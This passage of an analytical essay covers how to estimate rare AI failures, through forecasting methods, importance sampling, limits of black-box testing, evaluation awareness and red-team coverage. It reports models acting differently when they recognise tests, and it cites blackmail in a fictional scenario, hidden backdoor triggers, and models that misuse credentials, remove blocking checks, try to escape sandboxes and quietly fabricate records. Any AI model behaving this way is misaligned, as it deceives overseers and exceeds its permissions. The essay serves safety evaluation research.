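Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the most frequently quoted safety requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

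Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether anything could shorten such a test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system that should fail in only one out of a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing one copy would wait on average 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

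One possible shortcut is to track how software improves as programmers remove bugs, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and just finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

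Littlewood and Strigini explain why such trends flatten out. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In the command-and-control system they analyse, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability had improved by a factor of less than four, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without failures. This seems even more important for a language model, since retraining it to fix one failure can change its behaviour on every other input.

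Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Watts and Sokol's voting language models had the same weakness.

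Testing can't show that shared errors are rare enough either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested the system for a hundred years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Part of this problem doesn't apply to language models. Copies cost little, thousands of them can run at once, and the relevant failure rate is usually per query rather than per hour. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. With one input a month and tests lasting a tenth of a second, the average wait for the first failure falls to 16 days. But they add that testers must also work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer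 than producing it. Checking the answer may be the larger obstacle for an essay or a long plan.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test with no failures can still contain information about how close the model came to failing. A query that the model refused in the test might still produce something harmful one time in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure it for every query in a small test and use the highest values to forecast how high it would be for the worst query in a much larger set.

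They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions $\log S$ is close to a straight line at the top end:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. The worst of $n$ queries should have a score that about one query in $n$ exceeds, so they set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for the score, and convert it back into a probability:

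$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

In effect, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000. A query that dangerous would cause trouble soon after release, even though every query in the test had a much lower probability.

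To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of up to 90,000. On average, the forecast for the worst query was wrong by a factor of about 50. It was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by far more than 50. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250. Before a release, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

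Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. But a model can word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in a large set, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause harm.

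A billion queries is a million times as many as the largest of these tests used. Jones and colleagues think their line would extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation, but this is hard to check, and Butler and Finelli's hundred years without a joint failure are a warning against relying on a trend beyond the range where anyone has observed it. The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it.

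### Sampling from a less safe model

Estimating elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. If a model answers a query harmfully one time in 10,000, five hundred samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Taking more samples does reveal such answers. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

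Another language model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare false alarms matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if none did. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than that, but its errors could still account for some of the rarest cases.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, an old statistical method for rare events. They build a less safe version of the model, sample from that, and give each answer a weight that corrects for the change. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ to query $c$, let $q(x\mid c)$ be the same probability for the less safe version, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. With $k$ samples from the less safe version,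 the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original is

$$\hat Q(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i).$$

For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1/10,000 and the less safe version gives it with probability 1/2. Each appearance of the answer has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the less safe version will contain it. Their total weight, $250/5{,}000$, divided by 500 is 1/10,000, which is the original model's rate.

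The researchers create the less safe version by changing the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They tune this change and mix the altered model with the original so that the two don't differ too much, since otherwise a few samples with enormous weights could dominate the estimate. Developers need the model's parameters for this, so the method goes beyond judging outputs alone, though it still estimates how often harmful outputs occur.

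Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. Their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling, which took 10 to 20 times as many samples. But the comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 brute-force samples will include no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the researchers excluded queries where brute-force sampling had turned up none. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low for ordinary sampling to realistically confirm. The formula is correct on average, but if the less safe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, most estimates will be too low.

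An accurate rate of harmful answers to one request may also be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about making people feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 7 million. For a rewording that asked for almost exactly the same thing, it was about 1 in 700.

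To predict risk on new queries, Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the rate for many queries and look at how the rates are distributed. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries have a rate no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

They tested this by randomly assigning 30% of the reworded requests to a test set and treating the other 70% as use after release, and the predictions were accurate. The random split made the two sets alike, and rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both. Like Jones and colleagues' forecasts, these predictions hold only if users' queries resemble the ones testers measured. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before they answer. The researchers say the method could extend to longer conversations, but testers would then need a realistic model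 of how users reply.

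## Do tests reach the conditions and kinds of failure that matter?

The forecasts by Angell, Jones and their colleagues hold only if the system's use resembles the tests. If it doesn't, the size of the possible error in an estimate depends on how rare a condition is in testing and how common it is in use.

### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow. A customer in a snowy region uses it in snow on nearly every trip. If the car drives well in all other weather and badly in snow, it will perform much worse for this customer than it did in its tests.

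In the general version, a model's behaviour depends on a hidden condition $z$, which is 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest. Testers see inputs and outputs but not $z$. When $z=0$, the model behaves exactly as a safe model would. A share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs have $z=1$, as do a larger share $\delta$ of the inputs the model receives in use. The difference in average harm between inputs with $z=1$ and inputs with $z=0$ is $L$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

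If testers draw $m$ inputs at random, they miss the condition entirely with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Suppose it holds for one test input in a thousand, and they run a thousand tests. They will meet it once on average, but the number varies. They have about a 37% chance of meeting it exactly once, a 26% chance of meeting it more often, and a 37% chance of never meeting it:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37.$$

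If a system fails one in every 1,000 times on average, 3,000 independent tests have about a 5% chance of finding no failures, consistent with the rule of three. About 4,600 tests lower that chance to 1%.

After a complete miss, the results look the same as a safe model's. The testers have to give the same estimate in both cases, although the true rates of harm in use differ by at least $\delta L$. Srivastava proves that, however they calculate their estimate, its average error for at least one of the two models will be no smaller than

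$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the condition holds in half of all uses and always leads to harm, while the safe model never does harm. After a thousand random tests, the formula gives an average error of at least 4.6 percentage points. This bound is loose, and an exact calculation for this case puts the smallest achievable error at about 13 points. The number of tests needed to find the condition depends only on how rare it is in testing, even though missing it matters more when it is common in use.

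Testers don't have to choose inputs at random, of course. Someone who suspects a problem with snow can take the car to the mountains. Srivastava also gives a bound for testers who choose each input in light of earlier answers. The proof scatters the harmful condition over the inputs at random, so there is no pattern to discover and every input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of revealing it. The average error is then at least

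$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This result is far weaker than the one for random testing, because $\delta$ has dropped out. A condition scattered at random will on average be as rare in use as in testing, so the gap in the snow example disappears. With 125 tests and the same numbers as before, the bound is 11 percentage points for random testing and 0.02 for adaptive testing. The theorem falls well short of the claim in the paper's abstract that no evaluator who sees only outputs can reliably estimate the risk from such models. To get a condition that is common in use but that adaptive testers can't find, Srivastava uses cryptography, arguing that under standard but unproven assumptions, someone with a secret key could trigger harmful behaviour that no feasible amount of questioning would reveal.

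Srivastava says that the bounds describe worst cases and don't imply that ordinary training produces such models. The least realistic assumption is that the model behaves perfectly whenever the condition is absent. A car that handles snow badly probably also brakes a little late in heavy rain, and a tester who noticed this would have a reason to try snow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one safety test also tended to behave better in real use. Tests like those in the theorem never include the condition, so their scores couldn't have indicated which models would behave better in use.

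Some conditions are plausibly rare in testing but common in use. For example, agents now work on single tasks for hours, while many benchmarks consist of short questions. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It concluded that tests should match real runs in content and length, and found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. Testers can add a missing condition once they know what it is, but OpenAI learned about this one from failures that had already happened.

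### Opportunities too dangerous to offer

Testers deliberately leave out some conditions. To find out for certain whether an AI system would seize power if it could, they would have to give it a real chance to do so. Developers can train and test a system only where its mistakes are tolerable, and must then rely on it to behave well where a mistake could be catastrophic. If it fails there, they may not get another try. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most basic difficulty in giving advanced systems safe motives.

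He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend, Bob, wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the Moon safely at the first attempt. Developers need a system to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one they can imagine. If it behaves well in the first of these, that is some evidence that their method works, although a later situation may be dangerous in a new way.

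People trust their friends because they have seen them in many situations and know a lot about people in general. Developers don't have the same background knowledge about AI systems, but they can run far more experiments on them. They can test a system on a huge variety of safe inputs, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after every change to its training. Carlsmith expects that AI systems may soon go through much more behavioural testing than people do, even people in highly trusted positions.

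Several things weaken the comparison with Bob. Developers may misjudge a system's behaviour even on safe inputs, or recognise bad behaviour there without being able to correct it. They can't produce some inputs at all, so they can't observe, for example, how a system behaves after someone has really cured cancer. The system may be working against them, and they understand little of its internals. The range of safe tests also shrinks as systems become more capable, since a sufficiently manipulative system could be dangerous just to talk to.

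Developers can test a model with a fake opportunity to cause harm instead of a real one. In Anthropic's email test, for example, the employee the model could blackmail is fictional. But a fake opportunity is a good guide to how the model would behave with a real one only if the model mistakes the fake one for real, or would behave the same way in either case.

### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 conversations and agent runs from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model which kind it was looking at. Their main score is the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude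 Opus 4.6 scored highest. In all three commercial model families, the newest model tested scored highest, and developers have since released more capable models.

For a rough estimate of what such scores could mean for testers, suppose that a model misbehaves only when a situation looks real enough to it. Suppose also that its impressions of tests and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width. If one test in a thousand looks real enough, a model with a score of 0.89 would misbehave in about 9% of real uses, and one with a score of 0.76 in about 2%. In either case, a thousand tests would have a 37% chance of missing the problem. So even imperfect recognition can create the gap in Srivastava's snow example.

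This calculation assumes that models act on what they recognise, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether they do. They asked models directly whether they were being tested, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. They treat the results as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly.

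Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated safety audits. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

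*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That sentence had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

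OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction when it compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test (Hsu and Arnesen, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

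This seems to be because the agents often misunderstood what the test was for. When an agent correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The test cases and real cases matched only approximately, so some of the gap between them may come from other differences.

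Other researchers have edited models' reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which this changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so it may still recognise the test after the remarks are removed.

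If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean result puts an upper limit only on how often it fails in situations it takes for tests. Testers can't apply a standard correction because the error can go either way. The OpenAI test made models look less safe than they were in use, while peralice's results suggest that an obvious test would make Fable 5.2 look safer. OpenAI has started to track the gap by comparing tests with real use, which works for ordinary failures such as ignored warnings. For catastrophic failures there are no real cases to compare with, so developers would have to assume that a gap they measured on small failures also applies to very large ones.

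More realistic tests help, but OpenAI says that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Models can also recognise a replay of a real task as a test, because another model has to simulate the tools' replies and may introduce inconsistencies. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

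### What a red team has covered

Red-teamers search for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, so they can find conditions that a benchmark would miss. They often report how many prompts they tried, which describes their coverage of inputs but not of kinds of failure or of situations, such as long tasks, other languages or access to a company's files. If the delivery firm checked ten thousand orders, all from April, and looked only for low bridges, it would cover many inputs but only one season and one kind of failure.

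Expanding tests in one way doesn't necessarily broaden them in another. A hundred thousand single questions reveal little about what an agent does in its tenth hour of work. A team that watches all ten hours but checks only for leaked passwords won't notice that the agent has invented some of its data. For any language model, people have tried almost none of the possible inputs, since even a thousand-word vocabulary allows $10^{60}$ strings of twenty words. Testers therefore have to assume that the inputs they tried are similar to the rest in the ways that matter.

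In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a red team's attack success rate as an estimate, much as doctors use the survival rate in a clinical trial to estimate survival among future patients. The quantity being estimated depends on which harmful requests the team is interested in, what its attackers know and can do, and what counts as success. They argue that two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable things and each is a valid measurement. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found similar mismatches in red-teaming studies.

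One mismatch comes from the number of attempts per request. Suppose that model A has a 10% chance of answering harmfully on each attempt at any request, while model B always answers the same 10% of requests harmfully and never the others. With one attempt per request, both have an attack success rate of about 10%. If the team makes 50 attempts per request and counts any harmful answer as a success, the rate is 99.5% for A and still 10% for B. Somebody who compared A's rate from one study with B's from another could therefore find them about equal or far apart, depending on how many attempts each study made.

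Automated judges are another source of error. A team may want to know how often a model's answers violate a company's policy, but it usually counts the answers that a judge flags. If the judge misses violations written in one model's style, that model will look safer than it is. Even a perfectly measured rate applies only to the attacks that the team thought of.

### Estimating how many failures will be of a new kind

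A red team can learn something from its records about the failures it hasn't found yet. Suppose it has recorded 400 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 24 of them are the only examples of their kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* is that $24/400$, or 6%, of further failures found by the same search will be of new kinds.

This is because the last of the 400 failures to arrive was of a kind new to the team only if none of the other 399 was of that kind. Of the 400 failures, 24 were each the only one of their kind. If the failures were equally likely to arrive in any order, the last one had a 24 in 400, or 6%, chance of being new, and the next one has about the same chance.

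More formally, let $p_j$ be the probability that a failure found by this search is of kind $j$, and let $N_1$ be the number of kinds with exactly one example among $n$ failures. If the failures are independent, then

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n}=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the $n$th failure is of a kind that didn't appear among the first $n-1$. With a sample of this size, chance could easily shift the 6% by a percentage point or two.

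The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain or how serious they are. The 6% could consist of one fairly common kind or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. It is zero if the team puts every failure under "harmful answer" and 100% if it treats every failure as unique. Red-teamers also rarely work independently, because they follow up on what succeeds. If they reproduced old failures another 400 times without repeating any of the 24 unique ones, the estimate would drop to 3% (24 of 800), although the team had discovered nothing new.

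Above all, the estimate applies only to the search that produced the records. If a search can't find a certain kind of failure, then $p_j=0$ for that kind, and it adds nothing to either side of the equation. If the delivery firm's April trial ran until every kind of failure on its list had dozens of examples, the estimate would be zero, but the program might still send trucks over an unploughed pass in January. The estimate also leaves out any failure that appears only when a model doesn't detect a test, if it detects every test. It leaves out harm that the team doesn't count as harm too, because such cases never enter the records.

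A second search with a different design can reveal some of these gaps. Suppose another team, with different tools and ideas about what could go wrong, finds 100 failures. If its search were just like the first, about six would be of kinds missing from the first team's list. If 30 are, the first search's design left a gap. But the comparison can't reveal failures that neither search can find.

OpenAI now runs searches of this broader kind with AI agents called auditors. They are meant to find failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary use, that need conditions its existing tests don't cover, or that would be too serious to risk in practice. An auditor can change the task and its surroundings, watch how the model responds, and adapt its next attempt, so it can explore many more situations than a fixed list of prompts would. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials,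 removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and replacing lost records with invented ones without telling the user. A search that checked only whether the records were back in place would have counted the last case as a success.

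## Can people list the dangerous options?

Red-teamers and automated auditors search for failures that someone has at least a rough idea of, so what they can find depends on how well people can imagine what might go wrong. Critics such as Wentworth expect people to miss the most important questions. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about scientific theories since the 1980s, and psychologists have tested which possibilities people think of and how easily they overlook the rest.

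### The best of a bad lot

Doctors, detectives and scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. In *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen (1989) objected that people can compare only the hypotheses somebody has proposed, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". Comparing these hypotheses can't show that the true one is among them, so people need some other reason to think it is before they believe the best one.

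Write $T$ for "the lot contains the true explanation" and $r$ for the chance that the comparison picks out the true explanation if it is there. The winner is then true with probability

$$r\,P(T)\le P(T).$$

Suppose a scientist picks the true hypothesis nine times out of ten when it is among those she considers, but there is only an even chance that it is among them. The hypothesis she picks then has a 45% chance of being true, so it is more likely false than true.

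One reply is that people have a natural talent for finding the right hypotheses, perhaps through evolution. Van Fraassen answers that natural selection favours traits that helped in the past, which is no reason to expect new theories to succeed in the future. Another reply is that scientists must choose from the theories they have. He grants this, but says that a forced choice reveals little about belief, because people can be forced to act on the best option they have without believing that it is a good one. For example, a walker stranded in the mountains may jump a crevasse because a night in the open would almost certainly kill her, even if she expects the jump to kill her too.

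Van Fraassen also argues, more boldly, that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence at least as well as the best current one, and that most of them must be false. He concludes that scientists who know nothing else relevant to whether their theory is true should treat it as a random member of this mostly false class. But he thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, so the more modest point about the lot is safer to rely on.

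Stathis Psillos challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth probably lies outside the set of theories being compared. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven et al., 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, replies that anyone who wants others to believe the best theory in the set must first give reasons for thinking the set contains the truth. Anyone who wants to act on an AI system's proposal should, it seems, bear the same burden, since wrongly approving a plan can do harm even if nobody can name a better one.

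Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives the worry historical support. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fit the evidence of the time as well as the prevailing ones. One of his main cases is heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin didn't seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. If even the best scientists kept missing such *unconceived alternatives*, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

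A common reply to Stanford is that science now has better methods and far more people looking for alternatives. His cases are also fundamental theories about things nobody could observe at the time. A dispatcher who wonders why a truck is late has an easier task, because trucks have been late before. But some practical hazards resemble Stanford's cases. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants because, unlike the refrigerants then in use, they neither burned nor poisoned people. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not warn until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The earlier checks for fire and poisoning were sound, but nobody had listed ozone damage as a danger to check for.

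### Must someone vouch for the lot?

Peter Lipton, the most influential defender of inference to the best explanation, argued that people can always escape a bad lot by comparing a hypothesis with its denial, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with the case of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains all this better than "nobody broke in", which explains none of it, but any other hypothesis that accounted for the mess would beat its denial in the same way. Lipton also suggested ranking a hypothesis against its denial indirectly, by way of a third hypothesis. Dellsén shows that people who do this either end up judging a hypothesis that has already lost to a better one or have to make a comparison as difficult as the original.

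Lipton's other reply was that a good judge of theories must also be good at coming up with them. He argued that scientists can rank theories reliably only if their background theories are roughly true, and that they arrived at those by proposing and ranking earlier theories. Dellsén objects that ranking theories "reliably" could mean ranking them by how well the evidence supports them or by how close they are to the truth. People can weigh evidence well even if their background theories are badly mistaken. When Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift, the evidence favoured fixed continents, so geologists who ranked his theory second were judging the evidence well, although new evidence from the ocean floor later showed they were wrong. Ranking theories by how close they are to the truth would require sound background theories, but we can't assume that scientists always manage to rank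 them that way. Likewise, a reviewer's skill at comparing AI proposals doesn't guarantee that any of them is good.

*Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* (Schupbach, 2013) argues that van Fraassen blames a form of inference for what people put into it. "If p then q; p; therefore q" is a good form of argument, although it can lead to a false conclusion from a false premise. Schupbach says that to judge inference to the best explanation fairly, we should assume that the hypotheses being compared include a true one.

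Dellsén replies that the two cases differ, because a bad lot can produce a false conclusion even if every premise is true. Suppose someone hears scratching and tiny footsteps in the wall, and his cheese disappears. He considers only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these three explanations, but the cause is almost certainly a mouse.

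Dellsén seems right about the logic, but a footnote by Schupbach matters more for anyone reviewing an AI system's work. In it, he doubts that people would ever believe the best explanation unless they were already convinced that the true one was among their options. So both philosophers accept that someone has to judge that the options include the true explanation. They disagree about whether that judgment is part of the inference or comes before it.

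Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows people to infer the best available explanation only if they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. Dellsén prefers a weaker conclusion, that the best available hypothesis is only a working hypothesis for further research. By analogy, a firm could study the best plan on offer further before deciding whether to carry it out.

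### From explanations to plans

Suppose the routing program offers three routes and the dispatcher ranks the ridge road first. This doesn't show that the ridge road is safe. If $C$ is the candidate set and $y^*$ is her first choice, then

$$P(y^*\text{ is safe})\ \le\ P(\text{at least one route in }C\text{ is safe}).$$

She can't learn anything about the right-hand side from her ranking. She has to know something about how the program finds routes, or examine each route against a standard that doesn't depend on the other two. An AI system can also make the problem worse than it is in science, because the generator selects which plans reach the checker, whereas nature has no such control over which theories occur to scientists.

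In other ways the dispatcher is better off than van Fraassen's scientist. She can refuse all three routes. Also, at most one of several competing explanations can be true, while hundreds of routes may be safe, and she needs only one that is good enough. It doesn't matter if the program overlooked a safe route that is ten minutes faster.

Philosophers have tried a similar fix for explanations, requiring the best explanation to be "satisfactory" as well. Dellsén complains that nobody has spelled out what makes an explanation satisfactory. This is easier to do for plans, because we can check, for example, whether a truck fits under a bridge. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues that even belief in an explanation can be justified without comparing it with rivals, and the point is stronger for plans.

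But the bad lot problem returns in another form when the dispatcher judges that a route is good enough. She checks the dangers she can think of, finds that none applies, and concludes that the route is safe. Her conclusion depends on her list of dangers, just as the scientist's depended on a list of theories. Even if everything on her list is accurate, she may have left out the school that lets out at half past three.

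How much an incomplete list matters depends on what she does with it. Suppose each real danger on a route has an 80% chance of occurring to her, independently of the others. A route with one danger gets past her 20% of the time, but a route with three gets past her only 0.8% of the time, because noticing any one of them is enough for her to refuse. If instead she has the program fix the dangers she notices and then approves the result, a route with three dangers will keep at least one of them about 49% of the time:

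$$1-0.8^3\approx 0.49.$$

Asking for a different route is therefore safer than patching a bad one, at least if the new route doesn't share the dangers she overlooked. But after many refusals, the remaining bad routes will tend to be those whose dangers she never thinks of.

### What people overlook in a list with gaps

Engineers draw *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches and smaller branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports experiments with a tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". One group estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree without three of the named branches. Anyone who noticed the missing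 branches should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

Laypeople moved very few of the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems". The group that saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and vandalism. Another group saw the tree without those three branches, so it should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but it put only 14.0% there. If people had ignored the missing branches completely and scaled up the remaining ones to total 100%, they would have put 12.8% there. Experienced mechanics did better, but still put only about 22% there, when the right figure was 44% by other mechanics' estimates.

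*Fault Trees* also found that adding detail to the branches had little effect, while splitting one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important. Someone listing dangers can therefore make one seem more important without saying anything false.

Later experiments found the same effect, which psychologists call *pruning bias*, but researchers disagree about its cause. People may not think of the missing failures, and so judge them to be rare. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that ambiguity contributes, because people can fit a missing failure under a remaining branch. A bad cable that keeps a car from starting could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. People may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tried to separate these explanations by varying how credible the tree's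 source seemed and, separately, observing which causes people came up with themselves.

The cause matters when someone reviews an AI system's plan. Ambiguity would be fairly harmless, because the reviewer would still count the missing danger under another heading. If the danger doesn't come to mind, she may overlook it. If people trust whoever supplied the list, an AI system's list of the risks in its own plan could falsely reassure them.

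Expertise only partly solves this problem. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject gave more accurate and less biased estimates than people who knew less, but even they did not fully allow for what was missing.

These experiments measured people's estimates of how common the missing failures were, not whether people could name them. A mechanic who underestimated "all other problems" might have mentioned the ignition at once if someone had asked him what the tree left out. The results suggest that people looking at a tidy, incomplete list may see little reason to list other dangers, but they don't show that people are unable to do so.

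### How a hypothesis comes to mind

A model called HyGene offers a more detailed account of why some possibilities never get considered. Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, developed it to explain how doctors come up with diseases that fit a patient's symptoms, how auditors find the sources of accounting errors, and how people in general explain what they observe. In outline, it works as follows:

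1. What a person observes activates memories of similar past cases. In the model's mathematics, a memory's activation is the cube of its similarity to the present case, so one that is half as similar has only an eighth of the activation.
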